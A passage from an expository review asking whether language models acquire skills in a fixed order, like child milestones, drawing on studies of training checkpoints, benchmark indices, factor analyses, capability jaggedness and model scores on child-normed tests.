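The correlation averaged .81 across 45 pairs of models. It ranged from .64, between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia, to .93, between the OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For roughly bell-shaped data without ties, a correlation of .81 means that two randomly chosen tasks appear in the same order in both models about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

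Copying appeared first. Changing letter case, picking facts out of a short passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to also appeared early. Logic and simple world knowledge followed, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last. The absolute times at which skills appeared differed a good deal between models, so the study is much stronger evidence for a shared order than for shared timing.

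### How much the threshold matters

The agreement depends heavily on how the researchers define emergence. They repeated the analysis with *relative* thresholds, which count a skill as present once the model reaches some fraction of its own best score on that task. These are the results for nine of the models, which form 36 pairs:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
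|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% accuracy | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| Half of the model's own best | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | .50 | .08 | .77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how good the models eventually get. Suppose a strong model peaks at 90% on a translation task and a weak one peaks at 20%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, only the strong model ever acquires the skill. With a threshold of half the model's own best, the weak model counts as having acquired translation when it gets 10% right. That could happen very early, and it is weak evidence that the model can translate.

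If this is the whole explanation, correlations should fall a lot when a weak model meets a strong one, and only a little when the two models are similar. The study's pairwise results allow a rough check:

| Models compared | Above 50% accuracy | Half of own best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia with Pythia (3 pairs) | .88 | .81 |
| OLMo with Pythia (12 pairs) | .81 | .38 |
| OLMo with OLMo (6 pairs) | .89 | .59 |
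| Amber with Crystal (1 pair) | .91 | .49 |

The top two rows are consistent with this. Pythia is an older and generally weaker family. Under the relative rule, Pythia models still agree with each other but not with the OLMo models. The most extreme case is the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, whose correlation falls from .72 to .09.

The bottom two rows don't fit well with unequal strength as the explanation. Amber and Crystal are the same size, yet they lose almost as much agreement as the mismatched pairs. Even between the OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, agreement drops from .87 to .56. These rows don't refute the explanation, because models of similar size can have different best scores on particular tasks, especially when one has seen far more code. But unequal strength is probably not the only cause of the drop.

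A second cause is the treatment of tasks that a model never masters. With fixed thresholds, Liu and colleagues put all of these in one bin at the end of the ranking. Two models that fail the same tasks therefore agree about those tasks perfectly, without having learned anything in the same order. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a share $q$ of the tasks is beyond both models and that they learn the rest in completely unrelated orders. For a large number of tasks, the rank correlation is still

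$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

With $q = 0.3$ this is .65, and with $q = 0.4$ it is .77. Twelve of the 91 tasks ask for the final answer spelled backwards, and the models' accuracy on these was usually zero throughout training. Those 12 tasks alone would produce a correlation of about .34 between two models with nothing else in common.

Relative thresholds separate the same tasks and spread them through the order. If a model's best score on a 20-question task is two right answers, it counts as having acquired the skill at the first checkpoint where it gets one right, which may be luck. So the fixed rule probably overstates how similar the order is across models, while the relative rule understates it.

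A better test would use only tasks that both models eventually pass. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, came close to this while mainly studying a different question. They trained four versions of a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, three of them after a warm-up on different kinds of artificial data. They tracked 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, keeping only those on which at least one version reached 80%. The correlations between versions ranged from .56 to .90, with a mean of .77, over 10 to 15 tasks per comparison. This suggests that the skills the models do learn appear in a common order. But the four versions shared an architecture and the same web text, so they should agree more than models from different developers.

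Fixed thresholds are still the better choice for an ordered checklist, because an evaluator wants to know whether a model can translate, not whether it has reached half of its eventual best performance. But the comparison means that the .81 figure partly reflects the order in which skills arrive and partly reflects which skills are too hard for models of this size.

Short tests add noise under either rule. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right on such a task, but about a one in three chance of doing so at least once if it guesses afresh at each of 20 checkpoints. Requiring three passes in a row nearly removes this problem, and the mean correlation under that rule was still .79.

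### Composites that arrive before their parts

Liu and colleagues' hypothesis also predicts that a composite will never emerge before the simple tasks it combines. In 54 of 76 cases it didn't. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, which they call a weak inversion, and in three cases it emerged before both, a strong inversion. (They list 38 composites and don't explain why they count 76 here.)

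The 54 successes are weaker evidence than they look. "No earlier" includes ties, so a composite passes the check if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts, or if neither ever emerges. Composites can also emerge later simply because they require more than one correct step. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. The composite then misses the 80% threshold that both parts have passed, even though it requires no additional skill.

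Twenty-two inversions are a lot when so much favours the predicted order. All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter. In the examples, the simple version gives the model a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the correct answer is "t". The composites give it a single word, which may well be easier and could explain the inversions.

Some composites also have shortcuts. One asks the model to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the last letter, which is the first letter of the original word, so the model doesn't need to reverse anything. Another asks for the first letter of the plural of "child", which is the same as the first letter of the singular. The 17 tasks that Cheng and colleagues kept include both composites, but not the simple first-letter task or simple reversal.

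Walking includes standing, but the tasks here only appear to include each other, because their designers built them from steps that the model may not follow. An AI checklist would have the same problem, since a model that passes a test of "plan, then write the program" may have written the program without planning in the way the test's author imagined.

Knowing when the parts emerge also isn't enough to predict the composite. Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct each composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks in the same model, giving most weight to tasks that produced similar internal activity. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, when they used all the other tasks, and 19 to 32 points when they used only simple tasks. The method relied on the other tasks' scores at the same moment in training, so it did not forecast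 the composite's performance in advance.

### Repeating a training run

A comparison between two models mixes the effects of design and chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied fifty Pythia training runs to measure the effect of chance alone, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting values and in how the software shuffled and grouped the text.

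The researchers summarised each checkpoint's weights with a set of statistics and used a hidden Markov model, a method for dividing a sequence into hidden states, to sort the checkpoints into five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, training moved through the states in sequence without returning to an earlier one, and runs of the same size usually changed state at about the same time. The 14-million-parameter models left the first state after about 5,000 training steps, give or take 700. The other two runs, both among those with the largest models, returned to an earlier state and suddenly lost accuracy.

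These stages are patterns in the weights, though, and a model could pass through them in order while learning skills in a different order. The models' answers were much less alike than their stages. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about .5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that means two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time. Two runs of the same model can therefore get the same score while failing different questions. If an evaluator used only a few questions for each milestone, the order of the milestones could depend on which questions were chosen.

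Much of the change in this study happened early in training. Accuracy began to rise after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and the models' internal information about grammar and meaning had mostly levelled off by 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart. If the spacing was even, skills that emerged at 3 billion and 15 billion tokens would first appear at the same checkpoint, just as two milestones appear together when a baby reaches both between home visits.

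More frequent checkpoints show in finer detail the order in which models learn grammar. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports the same sequence in every training run. Models learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 steps, then learned finer classes of verb. They learned the long-distance links in relative clauses only after 1,000 steps.

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on generated problems for 44 skills from the American Common Core mathematics curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. A later version of the study found that the model learned skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, although its training text was in random order. The 44 skills are about a fifth of the curriculum for those grades and exclude the visual and conceptual ones. A correlation with school order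 is also a looser match than agreement between two models, because many individual skills could still be out of place.

### Why the orders are similar

One possible cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This explanation is hard to test on skills because researchers have no agreed way to measure how simple a skill is, and calling a skill simple just because it is learned early would make the explanation circular.

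*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) avoided this problem by using *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ words. The crudest prediction of the next word, a 1-gram prediction, uses only how common each word is. A 5-gram prediction also uses the previous four words. At each of more than 1,400 checkpoints, the researchers measured how closely the model's predictions matched the n-gram predictions for each $n$.

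Every model's predictions first came to resemble 1-gram predictions, then moved away from those and towards predictions based on longer sequences. This held for models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for two collections of text, and for three architectures, although the two newer architectures were tested only in small models trained on about 2 billion tokens. Larger Pythia models usually entered these phases earlier than smaller ones, but in another family the larger model entered them later.

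Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models "cannot help but first crawl through n-gram predictions". The metaphor is imperfect, since some healthy children never crawl, but the evidence for these phases is strong. However, they are phases in how models predict text, and an evaluator can't use them to determine whether a model will learn capitals before arithmetic.

Frequency may explain the same result. A short n-gram is always at least as common as any longer one that contains it, and models learn common words earlier than rare ones and forget them less often. *Humans and transformer LMs* has the same ambiguity, since the structures that its models learned late could have been rarer in the text. The school curriculum does too, because simple addition is probably much more common online than simultaneous equations.

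If simplicity sets the order, it should survive a change of training data, but if frequency sets it, a developer who adds a large amount of chemistry text could make chemistry skills appear earlier. Comparing Amber and Crystal is a natural test, because Amber was trained mostly on prose and Crystal on a lot of code. With fixed thresholds, their orders correlate at .91 or .87, a little above the average in each case. That counts against a strong effect of the data mix. However, most of the tasks concern common English words and short passages, which were plentiful in both models' training data.

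In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same text in different orders, including one sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words in it. Models of up to 410 million parameters went through the same sequence of internal stages in every case, and the order of the text mainly changed how long they spent in each. Like van der Wal and colleagues' work, this study identified the stages from the models' weights, not from tests of skill. The sorting by age was also less childlike than the method suggests, because the text with the lowest scores included a lot of computer code.

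A result for a larger model suggests the opposite. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture of data. One was trained on documents in random order, and the other on ordinary prose sorted from simple to complex vocabulary, with code and mathematics mixed in throughout. Both were scored in bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts the test text better. After 10 billion tokens, the sorted run scored 0.81 on coding against 1.99 for the random run, but was slightly worse on three general tests, such as 1.12 against 1.03 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. An evaluator who tested both models at that point could find one ahead in coding and the other in general knowledge. There was only one run of each kind, and the comparison was made early in training, so the gap may shrink later.

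The experiment by Cheng and colleagues also changed what models were trained on first. After a warm-up on formal logic, the model reached a mean accuracy of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model without a warm-up. The lowest correlation in the study, .56, was between the logic version and one warmed up on artificial bracket languages. The warm-up may therefore have changed the order of skills as well as their timing. But the researchers ran each version only once, so nobody knows how much two identical runs would have differed on so few tasks.

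Composition, the third candidate, can determine which of two tasks a model learns first when one task actually contains the other. The inversions show that such containment is rarer than the tasks' names suggest.

All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards, and the hardest tasks are school-level reasoning. The models also learned mostly from overlapping kinds of web text. A frontier model may reach every skill on Liu and colleagues' list very early in its training. These experiments can't show whether the skills that matter to evaluators now, such as running a long software project or finding security flaws, also appear in a regular order.

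### Losing and reordering skills

A milestone table is based on the assumption that a child who learns to walk will keep that ability, but language models can lose skills even during ordinary pretraining. In van der Wal and colleagues' study, accuracy fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps at every model size except the largest, and the smallest models lost the most. Earlier researchers attributed this kind of decline to an output layer too small to represent everything the model needs to predict. An emergence time records only the first success, so the checklist would still show a skill that the model had later lost.

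Nearly all widely used models also go through further training after pretraining. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses. The later version of Mishra and colleagues' study found that instruction tuning improved some mathematical skills and harmed others. If two skills are close together in the order, such changes could reverse them.

*Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own answers and strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Echo Chamber* that it amplifies behaviour the model already learned in pretraining. This does not necessarily preserve the original order of skills, because a behaviour can be present in pretraining and still be too rare to pass a test.

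*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* shows how such a skill can move earlier in the order. One of its tasks is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a model that looks at only some of the digits does no better than chance. With pretraining alone, a model needs extreme amounts of data or computing power to learn this. But if even a modest share of the training examples work through the problem at length, reinforcement learning can make the model produce these long answers more often, and the model learns the task efficiently. The paper proves this for a simplified type of model and reports the same pattern in Llama models on mathematical problems.

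A skill like this would come near the end of a list based on pretraining checkpoints, because it emerges very late or not at all. Reinforcement learning on the same model might move it ahead of skills that had been listed well before it. The order would then depend on which problems the developer chose to reward. Developers often choose mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers.

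Someone could test this by running the same tasks at every stage of training. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters and followed them through pretraining, further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running Liu and colleagues' tasks on models like these would show how many pairs of skills switch order at each stage. The test would not cover distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers and may pick up a late skill without ever passing the earlier ones.

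## Whether finished models pass easy tasks before hard ones

Evaluators rarely have a series of training checkpoints, so they can usually compare a finished model only with other finished models. A capability ladder can work without any record of training if models that pass a hard item also pass the easier ones, and if the items keep the same order of difficulty across model families. If item A is easier than item B for Claude models but harder for Gemini models, no single ladder is right for both families.

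Both conditions would roughly hold if models differed mainly in one general ability and each item required a certain amount of it. A stronger model would then pass whatever a weaker one passes, plus some harder items.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI makes this assumption in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions, into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

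$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that controls how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If every benchmark had the same slope, this would be the Rasch formula, applied to a whole benchmark's score instead of a single pass or fail.

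Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. The method works despite the gaps because different benchmarks were used to test some of the same models. If GPT-4 was tested on an old benchmark and a newer one, its two scores help to show how much harder the newer one is, which makes it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. The current index uses 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so the group sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

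A single capability number describes the scores fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Ho and colleagues calculated that figure on the same scores they used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula would predict new ones. A better test used *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. Ho and colleagues related capability to time horizon in about 60% of the models that had both, then checked the relation on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

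Even if models differed in only one ability, though, benchmarks might not have one order. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The weaker model does better on WeirdML and the stronger one does better on ARC-AGI. According to the formula, a model needs an ECI of about 128 to score 20% on WeirdML and about 139 to do so on ARC-AGI. To score 80%, it needs about 163 on WeirdML and 152 on ARC-AGI. A ladder would therefore put WeirdML first if the pass mark were 20%, but ARC-AGI first if it were 80%.

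Ho and colleagues also say that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared SWE-bench with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, across 34 models from 10 labs. The two scores correlated at .72 overall, but the slope of the relationship differed fivefold between labs. Some of that spread is probably chance, since each lab had only three or four models on average.

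### How many abilities the scores contain

Most benchmarks rank models similarly. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is .73. It is .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and .68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Mixing newborns with two-year-olds raises correlations on a child milestone scale for the same reason. For an ordered checklist, the relevant correlation is the one among models of similar overall strength, which is probably lower.

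Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on it, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

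The analysis filled in missing scores from the models with the most similar results, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are. The possible causes it discusses matter more for a ladder. Scores might rise together because one underlying ability governs them all, or because developers work on every skill at once to satisfy customers. If one ability governs them, an order found in today's models should also hold for the next ones. If developers' choices explain the pattern, the order reflects where they have spent their effort and could change with their priorities. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the second explanation.

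Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would explain the correlations between tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to language models, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was .56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models.

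One of their results shows how an ordered checklist could fail. Models with instruction tuning tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of .44) and lower on language modelling (−.50), so a tuned model could be ahead of an untuned one on reasoning but behind it on language modelling. However, this result compares different models rather than the same models before and after tuning.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed how 60 models from 24 families performed on 44 tasks. They found eight factors, or skills, including general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge, numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning. When they left out a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared with little change. When they allowed only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared.

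Eight factors don't rule out a general ability. Maimon and colleagues set their factors to be uncorrelated, so any ability common to all the tasks would be divided among the eight. They also say that eight is not the one correct number. But their analysis shows that a total score can obscure clear differences between models. Two of the models they analyzed had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, yet had different strengths.

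Their method can also shorten testing without an ordered checklist. They gave a new model 12 well-chosen tasks, used the results to estimate its level on eight skills, and predicted its scores on all the tasks. In a trial with 20 models, only one, a small BLOOMZ model, exceeded their error limit.

Different skills can also depend on different features of a model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model with four abilities. Mathematical skill was tied mainly to the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning mainly to the model's size. So a small model trained on a lot of text might pass a mathematics item before a common-sense item, and a large model trained on less text might do the opposite.

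### Reversals behind a perfect correlation

A ladder makes claims about individual items, and correlations between benchmark averages say little about those. Take three imaginary models and two benchmarks, one easier than the other. Suppose that each model's successes are spread at random over the questions within each benchmark, and draw one question from each:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Passes the harder question, fails the easier one |
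|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 16% of pairs |
| Middle | 80% | 60% | 12% of pairs |
| Strong | 90% | 75% | 7.5% of pairs |

Both benchmarks rank the three models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But each model often passes a question from the harder benchmark and fails one from the easier benchmark. When the middle model passes only one of two questions, one from each benchmark, it passes the one from the harder benchmark 27% of the time.

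Models with similar total scores differ a lot on individual questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and on 448 questions from GPQA. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, any two gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions.

A different answer isn't always a reversal, because both models may be wrong in different ways. But simple arithmetic limits how often that can happen. Suppose two models each get 75% right and give different answers to 30% of the questions. If $x$ is the share that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, equal accuracy means that the second also beats the first on a share $x$. Both are wrong on $0.25 - x$, and they may or may not choose the same wrong answer there. So

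$$2x \le 0.30 \le 2x + (0.25 - x)$$

and $x$ lies between 5% and 15%. On a Guttman scale it would be zero, since two models with the same number of passes would have passed the same questions.

### Noise and systematic reversals

Some of these reversals would disappear if the models were tested again. The Rasch model predicts a few of them, and an evaluator can reduce their effect by using several items for each milestone and repeating the test. A *systematic* reversal keeps recurring, so more testing only confirms it. If item B is consistently easier than item A for one family of models and consistently harder for the others, the ladder has the two items in the wrong order for at least one family.

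Yang and Wang consider the disagreements they found systematic because the prompts were fixed and the answers were generated without random sampling. This removes one source of noise, but a repeatable answer can still depend on incidental wording in the prompt.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) shows how much wording can matter. In its test of whether models follow instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 passed 96.0% of cases with the usual scoring, but only 88.0% when it had to pass all ten slightly different versions of a case. Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If every version had the same pass rate and each result were independent, GPT-5 would pass all ten versions in only 66% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in 16%. Both models did much better than that, so their failures must cluster in particular cases. Even so, a single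 pass by Qwen3-32B is a poor guide to whether it will pass a slightly reworded version.

Some reversals have an identifiable cause. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on problems in several languages. Its accuracy rose from 4.5% on easy problems to 35.7% on harder ones in Swahili, from 22.9% to 41.9% in Telugu, and from 47.5% to 50.9% in Bengali. On the harder problems, the model almost completely stopped reasoning in the language of the question and probably switched to one it handles better. Repeating the test would therefore not put the Swahili problems in the expected order for this model.

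Other models may lean towards one answer. In *RELIC* (2025), models had to decide whether a string of symbols obeyed a set of grammar rules. Most models found the same grammars and strings hard, which is good evidence for a shared order within one kind of task. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini agreed less with the others. They were biased towards answering yes, so they found strings that obeyed the rules easier than other models did. An evaluator could remove most of this effect by counting a milestone as passed only when a model correctly judges both strings that obey the rules and strings that break them.

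A scoring method can also make models appear better at hard tasks than easy ones when they aren't. In *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), four models scored an average of 53.2 on easy tasks, 59.0 on medium ones and 61.0 on hard ones. The study attributes this to its scoring, which gave more credit to longer and more structured answers, because the models wrote longer answers to hard tasks.

### Tasks that are easy for people

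People often notice when a model solves a difficult problem and then fails at one that seems trivial. *Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a model's errors fall on the items that people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured it in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. They rated each item's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" was rated 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word was rated 97.

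Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so the broad order held, but there was almost no difficulty range where the models could be trusted completely. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones.

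*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) tested the order more directly, using pairs of an easier and a harder question. Its consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easier question if it has solved the harder one. GPT-4 had the best score, 92.2%, so it failed the easier question in about one in 13 pairs where it solved the harder one. Its mistakes included misreading the question and being distracted by irrelevant details. Stronger models were usually more consistent.

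A task that people find easy can still fit in an ordered checklist for AI, even if models fail it. If the task is hard for every model, it belongs later in the order. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, which is very good at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. On a checklist for models, these puzzles would come after many advanced coding tasks.

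The study also found that the six models it tested had solved largely different puzzles, which would mean there is no order within this group, but the evidence is weak. Fable 5 solved three puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved nine, so if both had succeeded at random, they would have had fewer than one in common on average. GPT-5.5 even solved two puzzles without seeing the pictures.

Zhou later led work on a method that explains why only some items have a fixed order. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 after a 2025 preprint, rates tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o assigned the ratings using written descriptions of each level, and its ratings agreed closely with human ones. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 15 models on the same scales.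 Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines a model's ability on a scale as the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

The preprint gives a small example with four abilities. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Its strong third ability doesn't help. This leads to a rule for ordering items. If $d_k(x)$ is the level that item $x$ demands on scale $k$, then $x$ should come before $y$ for every model when

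$$d_k(x) \le d_k(y) \quad \text{for every } k$$

and $x$ demands less on at least one scale. When $x$ demands more knowledge and $y$ demands more reasoning, neither has to come first. The result is a partial order, like the one that best describes crawling and standing in babies.

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems. Other models should also score higher on GSM8K, because OlymMATH Hard requires far more reasoning. DeepSeek's model scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% on GPQA, which requires less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge. A model with more knowledge and weaker reasoning could easily do better on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, and such models exist. In this study, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved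 logic and abstraction.

Microsoft reports that the ratings predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That is useful, but not enough to support an ordered checklist. If a model passes 80% of tasks, always predicting a pass is right 80% of the time, and the remaining errors could include the unexpected failures that an evaluator worries about.

### Whether models are becoming more even

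According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the top models is shrinking. That concerns their overall performance, and two models can draw level while having different weaknesses. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure of unevenness within one model. They first compute $z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the human average on task $i$, and limit it to between −3 and 3. The jaggedness index is the spread of these values:

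$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives $J = 1.50$. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, which gives $J = 0.91$.

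Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks can't show that Gemini became more even in general. A test's maximum score also affects the index. Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25 of the 15 points in mathematics, so almost any further progress would have to come from the puzzles and would lower $J$. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a $J$ of about 0.47, because a perfect score is further above the human average in mathematics (about 42% of the maximum) than on the puzzles (about 64%).

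*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that models' 50% time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. But the ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon did not change. If models were becoming more dependable on tasks below their limit, this ratio should have risen towards 1.

The paper builds on an observation by Ord that the results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task. With a 50% horizon of $h$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

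$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

GPT-4 would complete a one-minute task 84% of the time and a four-minute task 50% of the time. If the results are independent, it would fail the short task and complete the long one in 8% of such pairs. Mythos would have the same rates for tasks of four hours and 16 hours, and it would almost never fail the one-minute task. On this simple model, progress makes AI systems reliable on tasks that were once near the limit, but they still complete harder tasks while failing easier ones just as often near their current limit.

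A model may have gaps even in the earlier milestones, and ordinary testing can miss them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial prediction task whose correct answers the researchers could calculate exactly. The networks' average error was less than one-thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set. Yet on sequences built to be difficult, some of the predicted probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but they show that a model with a very low average error can still make large errors on particular inputs. An evaluator who draws test items at random may never see those errors.

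## What happens when models take tests normed on children

Child psychologists have ranked many tasks by how hard they are for children. An evaluator could use one of their tests as a checklist for AI if the tasks that only older children can do were also the ones that models fail. The evaluator could then give each model a *mental age*, or *age-equivalent score*, which is the age $a$ at which children's average score, $m(a)$, equals the model's score, $s$.

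### Do models find the same tasks hard?

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of models and children so far. It uses six multiple-choice tasks from LEVANTE, an international project on children's learning, and answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia (1,020), Germany (339) and Canada (188).

| Task | What the child does | Options |
|---|---|---|
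| Vocabulary | Matches a word to a picture | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Mathematics | Identifies and compares numbers, does arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about what people in a story believe or feel | 2 to 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Finds the missing piece of a pattern | 4 |
| Mental rotation | Tells a rotated shape from its mirror image | 2 |

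The project's software chose easier or harder questions to suit each child, so the children's percentages of correct answers aren't comparable. LEVANTE instead scores most tasks with a Rasch model that allows for guessing. If an item has $k$ options, and a child who doesn't know the answer picks one at random, the chance of a pass is

$$P_{ni} = \frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{e^{\beta_n - \delta_i}}{1 + e^{\beta_n - \delta_i}}$$

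where $\beta_n$ is the child's ability and $\delta_i$ the item's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty passes a four-option item 62.5% of the time and a two-option item 75% of the time. From these scores, Tan and colleagues estimated how all the children would have done on every item, including the ones they never saw.

The researchers gave the same items to 22 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Nineteen were open models with between 256 million and 38 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

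Tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for models, and this agreement was closer for larger and more capable models. But even the three commercial models agreed with the children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. Models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics but poorly on matrix reasoning, and all were near chance on mental rotation. With only six tasks, one result like that has a large effect on the correlation.

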